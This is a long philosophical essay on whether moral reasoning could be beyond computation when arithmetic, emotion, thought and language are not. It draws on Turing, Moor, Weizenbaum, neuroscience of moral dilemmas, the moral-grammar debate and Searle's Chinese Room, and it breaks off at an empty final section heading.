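# Why moral reasoning might be beyond computation when arithmetic, emotion, thought and language are not

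## The challenge and what an answer to it must show

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are, rather than which ones are correct. Whether a machine could make such judgements is a question for both metaethics and the philosophy of mind. Many people who accept that a computer can do arithmetic, hold a conversation and perhaps have something like emotions still think that no computer could tell right from wrong. It is hard to say why. The brain that adds, talks and feels also judges that it would be wrong to lie to a friend. If a computer can reproduce the first three abilities but not the fourth, there must be a reason for the difference.

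People have doubted that machines could reason morally since the first digital computers. Turing (1950), a founder of the theory of computation, listed abilities that people said no machine would ever have, including the ability to "tell right from wrong". He noted that people usually offered no support for these claims, and guessed that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and each suited to one narrow purpose. He also suspected that many of the claims were really about consciousness. He answered several of them individually, but not the one about right and wrong.

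The list also includes using words properly, falling in love and being the subject of one's own thought. So Turing's doubters treated morality like language, emotion and thought, and denied machines all four. Someone who now grants machines the other three but not morality needs an argument for treating morality differently, which those doubters did not need.

### The argument

The challenge to that position runs as follows.

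1. A computer can in principle simulate everything that a brain does, to any precision needed.
2. Making a moral judgement is something that a brain does.
3. So a computer can in principle simulate the making of moral judgements, unless some feature of moral judgement exempts it.

The argument works equally well if we replace moral judgement with adding two numbers, fearing a dog, planning a journey or speaking English. The philosopher James Moor mentions a blunter version in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006): humans are machines and humans have ethics, so some machines have ethics. The longer version assumes less, because it requires only that a machine can reproduce what goes on in people's heads, not that people are machines.

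Taken strictly, the first two lines do not allow for the "unless" in the third, so an exemption for moral reasoning needs a specific basis. The brain might do something in moral judgement that no computer can simulate, which would make line 1 false. Moral judgement might require more than a brain, such as a moral fact outside the head, which would make line 2 incomplete. Or the argument might hold, but a simulated moral judgement might not be a moral judgement.

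Line 2 is the less controversial premise. In *Moral Rationalism on the Brain*, May argues from neurobiology that moral judgement draws on general capacities of the brain, such as inferring an action's consequences and the agent's intentions. Line 1 needs more care, because it depends on what computing and simulating are.

### Computing, simulating and instantiating

The standard definition of computation uses an imaginary device, the Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes it as having a finite number of internal states and an endless tape divided into squares, each of which can hold one symbol. At every step the machine reads the symbol in front of it. That symbol and the machine's current state determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

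A Turing machine can add two numbers in a few simple steps. For 2 + 3, the tape starts with two strokes, a plus sign and three strokes. The machine moves right until it reaches the plus sign, replaces it with a stroke, continues to the end of the row and erases the last stroke, leaving five. A problem is computable if a Turing machine could work out the answer by some such procedure, however long.

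The Church–Turing thesis, in a common form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, roughly any procedure that a clerk could follow with pencil, paper and no insight. The thesis does not prove line 1, though writers on the mind often think it does, because it is only about such procedures, and whether everything in a brain behaves like one is a further question. Pigliucci (2013) makes this objection to computational theories of mind, quoting Jack Copeland's warning that the thesis does not entail that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. Line 1 is therefore an assumption, though a widely shared one. It is weaker than the claim that the brain is a computer, because a computer can model things that do not themselves compute, such as a rock rolling down a hill, an example from the Stanford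 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010).

Turing considered one reason to doubt the assumption. Nerve impulses vary continuously, while a digital computer moves in discrete steps, and a small error about the size of one impulse may make a large difference to the next. He replied by comparing the brain to the differential analyser, a calculating machine that also worked with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print when asked for the value of pi. But it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable odds on each, and an interrogator would find the two machines very hard to tell apart. Similarly, a simulation of a juror's moral judgement would have to reach verdicts the juror might well have reached, about as often, but it need not match the juror's verdict on a particular occasion.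 Turing had in mind a test of typed answers, so his reply concerns the behaviour a brain produces and leaves open the question of conscious experience.

Simulating a process means modelling its steps, while instantiating it means being a real case of it. A machine that goes through the steps of adding 2 and 3 has added them, but a computer that models a storm produces no wind or rain. It is an open question whether moral judgement is more like addition or weather. John Searle has argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, and Roger Penrose that human thought goes beyond computation. If either is right, thought and language would be beyond computation too, so morality would not be a special case.

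### Why cognitivism sharpens the problem

Cognitivism is the view that moral judgements are beliefs, and so can be true or false. For a cognitivist, "Killing is wrong" describes killing, just as "Grass is green" describes grass. For a non-cognitivist, "Killing is wrong" means something closer to "Boo to killing!", which expresses an attitude and reports no fact. Bartlett (2023) gives these examples in *The Cognitive Gap* and adds that cognitivists take wrongness to be independent of anyone's opinion.

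That addition is narrower than standard usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* also counts error theorists as cognitivists, and they think that people who make moral statements are trying to state facts and always fail. It also includes those subjectivists who think "Killing is wrong" reports that the speaker disapproves of killing. So cognitivism alone does not imply that there are special moral facts a computer would miss.

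If cognitivism is true, moral judgement closely resembles things that the challenge's target has already conceded a computer can do. Suppose that a computer can simulate an engineer coming to believe that a bridge is unsafe. The engineer then judges that it would be wrong to send a loaded lorry across. According to the cognitivist, this judgement is another belief. It can be true or false, it stands in logical relations to other beliefs, and the engineer may give it up when new evidence arrives. If a computer can form the first belief but not the second, the cognitivist has to explain the difference without denying that the second is really a belief.

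Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, compared the main metaethical positions by how hard each would make it to build a machine that makes moral judgements. They recommended cognitivism as the easier option because sentences and symbols can express the content of a belief, and programs handle both well. Non-cognitivism would require the builder to simulate desires and emotions too, and they found it difficult to say what it would take to give a machine the quality of fear or happiness.

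This does not help a non-cognitivist who has conceded that a computer can simulate whatever the brain does when it has emotions. If moral disapproval is an emotion, then a computer can simulate that too. The non-cognitivist could withdraw the concession and say that feelings are beyond any machine, but then the obstacle would apply to emotion as a whole, and to morality only because it involves emotion.

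Versions of non-cognitivism that do not rest on emotion also give no reason to think moral reasoning is beyond computation. R. M. Hare took moral judgements to be a kind of prescription, addressed to everyone in relevantly similar circumstances. Allan Gibbard took them to express the acceptance of norms, and later of plans. People prescribe with language, and planning is a kind of thought, and neither language nor thought is assumed here to be beyond computation.

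In psychology and cognitive science, "cognitivist" also means someone who holds that the mind works by processing information. Such researchers have modelled moral ability on linguistic ability. The lecture notes *A Linguistic Analogy* pair the question of what humans compute to track the syntax of a sentence with the question of what they compute to track moral attributes. The challenge applies with at least as much force to these cognitivists, because they already describe moral judgement as information processing. They could exempt moral judgement from computation only by holding that it involves processing that no Turing machine can perform, and they would have to explain why such processing occurs only there. From here on, "cognitivism" has its metaethical sense.

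### Verdicts, reasoning and agency

People who say that morality is beyond machines may mean that a machine could not reach the right moral verdicts, that it could not do the reasoning that leads people to them, or that it could not be a moral agent. A moral agent is a being that acts for moral reasons and can be held responsible.

A cash machine that always pays out the correct sum does what honesty requires without reasoning about honesty. Moor, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), calls such a device an implicit ethical agent, because its designers have built the ethical consideration into it. He ranks ethical impact agents lower, because they merely have good or bad effects, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant information in varied situations and work out what to do when principles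 conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the property of having thoughts that are about something). Moor's standard example is a normal human adult.

The challenge applies most directly to moral reasoning, which is what an explicit ethical agent does. Moor considers the objection that there is no algorithm for ethics. He replies that, if so, people who act well must manage without one, and asks why a robot could not have a similar procedure. This reply is effective against someone who accepts line 1, but someone who rejects it will say that a robot cannot copy the human procedure.

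The challenge implies only that a machine which faithfully simulates a person would get moral questions right as often as that person does, with the same prejudices and lapses. Frank and Klincewicz compare such a system to a weather model and contrast it with a "moral microscope", a machine that would detect moral facts people had missed. They point out that we could check the microscope only by comparing its answers with our own considered judgements. The weather model is compatible with every metaethical position, because it copies human psychology whether or not that psychology tracks any moral facts. A sceptic who shows that the microscope is impossible has therefore not yet answered the challenge.

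The argument does not establish that a computer could be a moral agent. Line 3 yields only a simulation of moral reasoning, and simulating a moral agent is not enough to be one. A cognitivist could accept that a computer can model every step of a person's moral reasoning and still deny that anything in the computer deserves blame. That position is coherent, but much weaker than the claim that moral reasoning is beyond computation.

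### "Cannot" and "should not"

Some of the best-known objections to machines making moral decisions do not depend on machines being incapable of making them. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), Moor treated competence as an empirical matter. Where standards are clear, as in betting on horses, a record of hits and misses is enough to establish how good a decision-maker is. Where standards are fuzzy, as in grading essays, one must also examine the justifications, which in principle one can do with a computer just as with a professor.

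Moor separates the question of whether computers can make a decision from whether people should let them, and he allowed that people might be right to do so even in matters of life and death. His one firm exception was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are. He reasoned that we want computers to work for our ends, so we do not want them changing those ends. This reason does not depend on computers being incapable of such decisions. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that anyone can maintain this prohibition, because values are intertwined with the decisions that computers already make. If anything, that objection makes it harder to argue that computers are incapable of deciding questions of value.

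The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum is harder to classify. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. *The Limits of Computation* recounts that he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In a 1976 book he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but insisted that they ought not to be given such tasks. The AI researcher John McCarthy read the book as denying that computers could reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976) answered in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He agreed that a main point of the book was that there are tasks computers should not do.

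Weizenbaum also makes a claim about what computers cannot do. He held that a computer must learn about the world differently from a human being who is brought up in it, so its intelligence stays "alien" to some human affairs, and even its correct decisions would rest on bases no human being should accept. Moor replied that this confuses lack of information with lack of competence. An informed outsider can decide well, as a visiting physician may make better medical decisions than anybody in the community. A reply closer to the present challenge is that a simulation of an adult human brain would keep whatever effects upbringing had on that brain. Weizenbaum's argument may well hold against machines that acquire their knowledge in some other way, but it gives no reason to think that such a simulation would be alien.

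Whitby (2011), in *On Computable Morality*, likewise separates "Can it be done and, if so, how?" from "Should it be done?", but notes that the questions overlap because some technical ways of doing it may be more acceptable than others. Earlier, in *Computing Machinery and Morality*, Whitby (2007) had asked when people would accept a moral judgement made by a machine, and argued that in some circumstances they would. Their acceptance does not settle what a machine can do, since people might accept bad moral advice or refuse good advice.

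### Three requirements on a separating feature

Anyone who wants to keep moral reasoning out of a computer's reach, and to leave the other four capacities within it, needs a feature that meets all of these conditions:

- Moral reasoning has the feature.
- Arithmetic, emotion, thought and language lack it.
- No computation could reproduce it.

In the second condition, "thought" has to mean thought about matters other than morality, because moral reasoning is itself a kind of thought and otherwise no feature could meet the condition. The condition is still demanding, since thought about other matters includes law, medicine and history. If moral reasoning shares the feature with medical diagnosis, and the feature does block computation, then it blocks diagnosis too, and the concession that thought is computable has to be withdrawn. The third condition concerns what is possible in principle,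 so it would not be enough to show that no existing program has the feature.

Disagreement is an easy test case. People argue about capital punishment for decades without settling it, sometimes when they agree on all the other facts, and one might conclude that there is no answer for a computer to compute. Moral reasoning does produce lasting disagreement, so it meets the first condition.

Subjects other than ethics also have fuzzy standards. Historians disagree about the causes of wars, and critics about the meaning of poems. Moor's example was MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that used over 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. A perfect score was impossible because the experts themselves disagreed about some therapies.

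MYCIN is also evidence against the third condition, because the program gave advice, with reasons, on questions that specialists disagreed about. More generally, simulations of two people who disagree about capital punishment will reproduce their disagreement. Non-cognitivists cite lasting moral disagreement in support of their view, and it may be good evidence that moral judgements are not beliefs, but it has no bearing on whether a computer could make those judgements.

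## Whether the brain has a separate capacity for moral judgement

If one part of the brain did nothing except judge right and wrong, a sceptic could suppose that this part alone was beyond simulation. Many psychologists and neuroscientists doubt that there is such a part, and think that people make moral judgements with abilities they also use for other purposes. Their view supports a second argument against the sceptic, the argument from parts:

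1. Moral judgement is a combination of emotion, reasoning, language and the reading of other minds.
2. A computer can simulate each of these.
3. If a computer can simulate all the parts of a process, it can simulate the process.
4. So a computer can simulate moral judgement.

Reading other minds means working out what people believe, want and intend. People do this constantly when they aren't making moral judgements, for example when playing cards or looking after toddlers, so it is part of the non-moral thought that the sceptic already accepts is computable.

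The original challenge relied on the simulation premise, that a computer can reproduce everything a brain does. The argument from parts relies instead on the sceptic's concessions about emotion, thought and language, and on an empirical claim, in line 1, about what moral judgement consists of.

### Brain imaging of moral dilemmas

Some of the best-known evidence for line 1 comes from the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues, who in 2001 and 2004 reported scanning people's brains as they considered moral dilemmas. Berker's *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) describes the experiments closely in order to criticise them. The experiments grew out of two cases. In one, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and its driver can save them by steering onto another track, where the trolley will kill one man. In the other, you are standing on a footbridge and can save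 the five only by pushing a very large stranger into the trolley's path. Most people think it appropriate to steer and inappropriate to push, although in each case one person dies instead of five.

Greene's team proposed that two kinds of process compete to determine our verdict. Fast emotional responses lead us to judge that we shouldn't push, which fits deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Slower, unemotional reasoning leads us to judge that we should steer, which fits consequentialism, the view that only results matter.

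Scanner data are noisy, so the team needed many dilemmas of each kind. They classed a dilemma as personal if the action would probably cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and did not merely deflect an existing threat onto somebody else. In the first of the 2001 experiments, nine people answered 14 personal dilemmas, 19 impersonal ones and 20 with no moral content, such as one about which way to steer a turnip harvester. Nine other people then answered a revised set. The 2004 paper added 32 new participants and pooled their data with the second group's.

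Personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions that researchers associate with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and, in the larger study, the amygdala. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the parietal lobe, which people also use for abstract reasoning and holding information in mind. Researchers had already seen all these regions active in tasks unrelated to morality, as we would expect if line 1 is true.

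Berker found several weaknesses in the case for two competing processes. Activity in the posterior cingulate, one of the "emotional" regions, was associated with consequentialist answers to personal dilemmas. The response times were also misleading. Greene's team had reported that people took 6.8 seconds on average to approve of a personal harm and 5.0 seconds to reject one, which fitted the prediction that people who approve must first overcome a feeling. But the personal dilemmas included some very easy questions, such as whether to push an unpleasant boss off a building, and nearly everyone quickly said no. When the team left such cases out, they found no reliable difference. Other researchers reanalysed the data in 2009 and concluded that it went against the prediction.

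The rule for sorting the dilemmas was faulty too. In a case invented by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the trolley's path, and pushing the turntable will swing them clear but crush a bystander. Pushing it counts as a personal harm under the rule, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. Greene later accepted that the rule did not work. Berker still thought the imaging results made some version of the two-process theory plausible.

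The argument from parts can survive if that theory is wrong, because line 1 does not depend on which ingredient produces which verdict. Berker also raised a more serious problem for the argument. Imaging reveals correlations, so a region that does one job in non-moral tasks might do a different job in moral ones. Berker warned that it would beg the question to assume that the "reasoning" regions handle reasoning in moral cases too. A scanner also measures blood flow in patches of tissue that contain a great many neurons, so a small circuit devoted to morality could be hidden in a region known for something else.

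### Brain damage and brain stimulation

Studies of patients get closer to causes because they can show how moral judgement changes when one ingredient is weak or missing. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six people with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that is necessary for normal social emotions. The patients' intelligence was largely intact, with IQ scores from 84 to 143, but their physical responses to disturbing pictures were abnormally weak. Clinical interviews and reports from relatives showed that the patients had seriously reduced empathy and embarrassment, and that most also had seriously reduced guilt. The comparison groups were 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people.

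Everyone answered 50 scenarios adapted from Greene's set, of which 18 were non-moral, 11 impersonal and 21 personal. The groups did not differ significantly on the non-moral or impersonal scenarios. On the personal dilemmas, the odds that a patient would endorse the harmful action were 2.81 times those for healthy people and 3.30 times those for the other brain-damaged group.

This difference came from 13 hard cases on which the comparison groups were divided, such as smothering one's baby to save several people. In those cases the odds ratios rose to 4.70 and 5.38. In the eight easy cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, the patients rejected the action every time, as almost everyone else did. Koenigs and colleagues concluded that the damage had not caused a general deficit in moral judgement. The patients still knew the rules against harming people and in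 favour of saving them, but seemed to lack the feeling that normally helps people choose when the rules conflict.

Six patients is a small sample, and one of the key comparisons only just reached statistical significance. Berker points out that Greene's team had asked whether an action was appropriate, while Koenigs's team asked "Would you…?" What people would do can differ from what they think is permissible. Berker also reports an objection by Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza that the damage extended into a part of the brain associated with reasoning, and so impaired more than emotion.

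Weak emotion may not even be the right description. Patients with this kind of damage are unusually likely to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game, where refusing a share of some money leaves both players with nothing. The review *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes this as an exaggerated response, and casts doubt on whether a simple change in emotional responsiveness can explain both results. Koenigs and colleagues suggested that the patients feel less concern for others but lose their temper easily when provoked. Either way, the explanation relies on emotions that also operate outside morality.

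The main result has held up in other groups of patients. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists studies in which people with frontal injuries, or with a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes, were also more willing to endorse personal harms. Damage elsewhere can have the opposite effect. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, approved of sacrificing one person to save several less often than the comparison group did. Line 1 should therefore probably include memory, though computers have memory too.

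The ability to work out what other people think also measurably affects moral judgement. Suppose a man cuts what he thinks is a climber's rope, meaning to kill her, but it is only a loose end and she is unharmed. Most people condemn him for what he intended. To do so they have to work out what he believed, and the right temporoparietal junction, a patch of the brain's surface above and behind the right ear, helps them do it. According to MIT News, the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe had identified the region's role in understanding other people's thoughts about ten years before she and others tested its role in moral judgement.

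*Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation* (Young, Camprodon and colleagues, 2010) reports that test, which used magnetic pulses to interfere briefly with the region. According to Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation*, eight people received the stimulation before they read the scenarios, and in a second experiment 12 people received it at the moment of judgement. They rated actions from 1 (absolutely forbidden) to 7 (absolutely permissible). In both experiments, people relied less on the actor's beliefs or intentions than they did after stimulation of a control site. In particular, they judged failed attempts to do harm more permissible.

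The result came from samples of eight and 12 people, so it needed support from other laboratories, which have provided some. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, used a weak electric current instead of magnetic pulses. According to the review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, one of their treatments reduced the blame people gave to failed attempts, and the reverse treatment increased the blame for successful harms. Preliminary data from 28 people in Bioethics Today's *Mapping the Moral Brain* also suggest that inhibiting the region may change how people judge the person who acts. In a larger experiment, *Rapid rTPJ-driven cortical interactions encode malicious intentions during implicit moral evaluation*, 66 adults watched clips of deliberate harm, accidental harm and neutral actions while attending to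 something non-moral. The researchers concluded that the region helps the brain register malicious intent even when people are not asked for a moral judgement.

The patients and the volunteers all still made moral judgements, but with one ingredient weakened, and their verdicts changed as one would predict from its role elsewhere. This fits line 1 well but does not prove it, because a system devoted to morality would also need information about people's intentions and how bad an injury is. It would go wrong in much the same way if the regions supplying that information stopped working properly.

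### The comparison with grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail argues, by analogy with Noam Chomsky's theory of language, that the brain has a dedicated system for moral judgement. Fu (2023) sets out the comparison in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?* before rejecting it. Chomsky observed that children reliably learn the grammar of their first language, although what they hear is consistent with countless other grammars and nobody teaches them the abstract rules. He inferred that they are born with a language faculty whose principles limit the possible grammars. Mikhail thinks morality is similar, because its rules are complex, children master them without explicit teaching, and adults apply them quickly and without effort.

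To show that the rules are complex, Mikhail varied the trolley problem in six ways. In one case, Ned can divert a train onto a side track, where it will hit a man heavy enough to slow it down so that five others can escape. Oscar's case is the same, except that the train will be slowed by a heavy object with a man standing in front of it. Ned would be using the man's body to slow the train, while for Oscar the man's death would be a side effect. People judged the six cases differently, although each was a choice between one death and five. Only one of the six required anyone to throw a man by hand, so Greene's distinction between personal and impersonal harm cannot account for the whole pattern. Mikhail concluded that people unconsciously analyse an action into means, ends and side effects before they judge it. Fu notes that Mikhail also cites evidence that three-year-olds already take motives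 into account.

If Mikhail is right, line 1 is false, because moral judgement has a component of its own. But this does not help the sceptic, because language also has a dedicated faculty on Chomsky's theory, so having one cannot be what separates morality from language. A pocket calculator is dedicated to arithmetic, so being dedicated to a task does not make a system hard to compute.

Mikhail's theory would make moral judgement easier to compute than many people suppose. A grammar in Chomsky's sense is a system of rules that gives a structure to indefinitely many sentences. A moral grammar would take the description of an action, distinguish what the agent intended from the side effects, and produce a verdict. A programmer who knew the rules could write them as a program. Gerrans and Kennett (2006), in *Is cognitive penetrability the mark of the moral?*, explain that cognitive scientists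 use the word "module" for a subsystem that computes automatically, whatever the person believes or wants. A visual illusion persists even in someone who knows it is an illusion, because the system that produces it doesn't use that knowledge. If moral judgement came from a module of this kind, a simulation of it could leave out most of what a person knows.

### General learning

Fu argues that the brain has no separate module for moral judgement, and that people acquire moral norms with the same general abilities they use to learn the rules of a game. To support this, Fu compares morality with language in three respects.

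The first is learning. Children have to learn a first language early to master it, whereas people can learn or replace moral norms throughout their lives, and parents can teach the basic ones directly. The second is how the system handles information. Fu says a built-in moral grammar ought to give everyone in a community the same morality, but members of one society disagree deeply enough to fight civil wars. The third is the brain. Fu cites a 2011 study by Carolyn Parkinson and colleagues, which found that judgements about harm, dishonesty and disgusting acts drew on different brain systems, associated with understanding actions, inferring what others think, and emotion.

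Moral views stay open to change throughout life, which is hard to reconcile with a closed module. Civil wars are weaker evidence, since people also fight them over power and territory, and an inborn moral grammar might allow for more than one morality, just as an inborn grammar of language would allow for both English and Mandarin. The differences between Mikhail's six cases also count against Fu's claim that the basic moral rules are simple. The third comparison is not conclusive, because Fu accepts that a single faculty could in theory be spread over several parts of the brain. Gerrans and Kennett describe another reason for doubt, from the psychologist Valerie Stone. The human prefrontal cortex expanded recently in evolutionary terms, and Stone thinks it unlikely that we have since evolved hard-wired systems for the abstract side of morality, such as applying rules about harm to actions.

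Fu also argues from language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and then from human ratings of their answers. Fu described cases to ChatGPT (GPT-4), including an act of plagiarism and a kindergarten teacher with one sweet and six children. The program identified the relevant norms, honesty and fairness, and applied them in its advice. Fu counts this as a form of moral cognition, though without emotion or agency, and infers that a system can learn moral norms without an inborn faculty for them.

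If that is correct, it refutes the claim that moral learning is impossible without such a faculty. It does not show how children learn, because they manage with far less text, as Fu acknowledges. The argument is also hard to use against a sceptic about computation, who will deny that the program was engaged in moral cognition at all. Fu's definition requires a system to detect norms, store them and apply them in new situations, and a sceptic who thinks that moral reasoning involves more will not accept that definition.

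Fu concludes that moral cognition is general and open to influence from everything else a person knows. This would make it much harder to simulate than a module, since almost any belief might bear on a moral question. That could encourage the sceptic, but planning a journey and diagnosing an illness are hard to simulate for the same reason, and the sceptic has granted that computers can simulate both.

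### Whether the whole could exceed its parts

Even if line 1 is true, line 3 still looks like the fallacy of composition, because a whole can have a property that its parts lack. A brain can understand English, for example, though no single neuron does. Moral judgement might likewise be beyond computation even if everything that goes into it is computable.

Computability usually carries over from parts to wholes, so this objection is weaker here than it would be for many other properties. If a computer can simulate two processes, it can pass the results of the first to the second. For the man with the rope, it would work out from the story what happened and what he believed, generate the reaction of alarm, compare the case with others and arrive at a verdict. If the steps influence one another, it can update them all a little at a time. A finite number of computable parts can form an uncomputable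 whole only if the connections between them are uncomputable.

Line 3 should therefore mention the connections as well as the parts. In the brain, the connections are nerve fibres and chemical signals, and the same kinds of signal operate within each part. Fearing a dog also involves several abilities, such as sight, memory and emotion, and the sceptic already accepts that a computer can simulate that fear. To resist the repaired argument, the sceptic would have to find a kind of connection that occurs only in moral judgement, and there is no sign of one in the imaging or patient studies described above.

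The objection is more useful to a cognitivist who denies only that a computer could be a moral agent. Being responsible for a judgement, or being conscious of making it, could well be a property of the whole person that simulating each part would not reproduce.

Another weakness of the argument from parts is that its list of parts may be incomplete. The hippocampus study suggests that the list omitted memory, and other parts may be missing too. If a missing part is in the brain, a defender of the argument can reply that a computer could simulate it too, but this reply assumes the general simulation premise, which the argument from parts was meant to avoid. If the missing part is outside the brain, as a non-natural moral fact would be, neither argument covers it.

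### Causes and justification

Explaining what causes a judgement does not show whether it is justified. This matters in the dispute over Greene's experiments because Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer argued that the findings give us reason to distrust deontological intuitions, such as that it is wrong to push the stranger, but not consequentialist ones.

Berker considers several arguments for discounting deontological intuitions. One is that emotion produces them, but this discredits them only if emotion is a poor guide to right and wrong, which many philosophers deny. Another is that these emotions are mental shortcuts and so prone to error, but nobody can know how often a shortcut goes wrong without already knowing the right answers. A third is that the intuitions are left over from our evolutionary past, but evolution presumably also shaped our consequentialist intuitions and our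 ability to do mathematics.

Berker thinks that Greene and Singer's best argument is that deontological intuitions respond to something morally irrelevant, namely whether a harm is up close and personal. But the claim that this is irrelevant is itself a moral judgement, not a finding from brain scans, and the argument is just as strong without any reference to the brain. Berker allows that brain research might suggest where to look for a confusion, much as a friend might suggest a theorem to try in a proof, but the proof's validity wouldn't depend on the friend's suggestion.

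The lecture notes *Conclusion* treat the experiments as more relevant. They defend a reconstruction of a later argument by Greene, according to which we cannot gain ethical knowledge by starting from judgements about particular cases that we have not inferred from anything else. This would not show that consequentialism is true, but it would limit what people can claim to know from such judgements, and a simulation of those people would have the same limits.

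Berker's criticism helps the cognitivist. If it is right, finding emotional activity in the brain of someone who judges that pushing is wrong does not show that the judgement is false. Gerrans and Kennett make a related point in defence of rationalism, the view that moral judgements must be responsive to reasons. Evidence that many moral judgements are automatic does not refute rationalism, provided that people can also reach them by deliberation and revise them in response to argument. A faithful simulation of a person would preserve that ability, because it would revise its judgements whenever the person would.

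The gap between causes and justification does little to show that moral reasoning is beyond computation, because arithmetic has the same gap. A description of a calculator's circuits explains why it shows 5 after someone enters 2 + 3, but not why 5 is the correct answer. The calculator gives the correct answer anyway. A cognitivist who thinks moral reasoning is different would have to show that the truth of a moral judgement affects what happens in the brain in a way that the truth of a sum does not.

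## Arguments that no program could have a mind

Some philosophers argue that no computer program could think or understand anything, however well it performed. If they are right, no program could make a moral judgement either, so a cognitivist who wants to show that moral reasoning is beyond computation might use their arguments. But this cognitivist has already accepted that arithmetic, emotion, thought and language are not beyond computation, and the same arguments would rule out at least thought.

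### The Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, most people say no, although the story leaves this out. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts took this to mean that the program understood the story.

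Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, is alone in a locked room. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, which are background information, a story and some questions, but nobody tells him this.
2. They also give him rules in English for matching Chinese symbols with one another by their shapes, and for choosing which symbols to pass back out.
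3. He becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
4. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. When the same people ask him about stories in English, he knows what the questions mean.

Searle has everything the program could give a computer, but he understands nothing of the stories. He infers that a computer running the program doesn't either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the general argument he later built on this case. Programs are purely formal, meaning they operate on symbols by shape alone, while minds have contents, since thoughts are about things. Manipulating symbols by shape is not enough to give them meaning, so running a program is not enough to have a mind. Searle assumed perfect answers from the start, so the great improvement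 in programs since 1980 does not refute him.

Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Ned Block and David Cole object that there might then be two minds in his head, only one of which understands Chinese. If so, the English speaker's failure to understand Chinese wouldn't show that the other mind fails to understand it too.

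Another reply is closer to the challenge about morality. Suppose that the program simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story. Searle replaces the symbols with water pipes, one connection for each synapse, and has the man open and close valves as the program directs. The right answers come out, but Searle finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. Here he relies less on knowing his own mind and more on an intuition about what water pipes can do. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland warn against such intuitions. They give the example of someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and might wrongly conclude that light cannot be electromagnetic waves.

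Philosophers disagree about whether the Chinese Room argument is sound. If it is, it applies to far more than morality. The argument is primarily about language, but Searle also applies it to arithmetic and emotion. He says that a computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" does not know that "4" means 4, and that love and pain are neither harder nor easier for a computer than cognition is.

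Searle accepts that machines can have minds, since he regards brains as machines. He also allows that people might build an artificial machine that thinks, provided that it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denies only that a program could supply those powers.

### Searle's three questions

In a later lecture, Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, distinguished three questions that people often run together.

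*Is the mind a computer program?* Searle answers no, because of the Chinese Room.

Searle accepts the simulation premise. He says that a digital computer can obviously simulate the operations of the brain, in the same sense that it can simulate the weather, the New York stock market or the pattern of airline flights over Latin America. He derives this from the Church–Turing thesis, which does not establish it alone, for the reason Copeland gave.

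In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle argues that the title question has no clear sense, because something is a 0 or a 1 only if somebody treats it as one. By that standard, he says, the wall behind him was running a word processor, since some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure. Critics reply that the wall wasn't running the program, because running a program also requires that the right steps would have followed if the input had been different.

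Searle answers no to the question about minds but yes to the question about simulation. Someone who accepts both answers should accept that a computer can simulate a person deciding whether to break a promise, and can reach the verdicts that person might have reached. Searle would add that nothing in the computer has judged anything. The Chinese Room argument is therefore compatible with the conclusion of the original challenge, and rules out only the further inference from simulating a moral judgement to making one.

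### Furnaces, routes and sums

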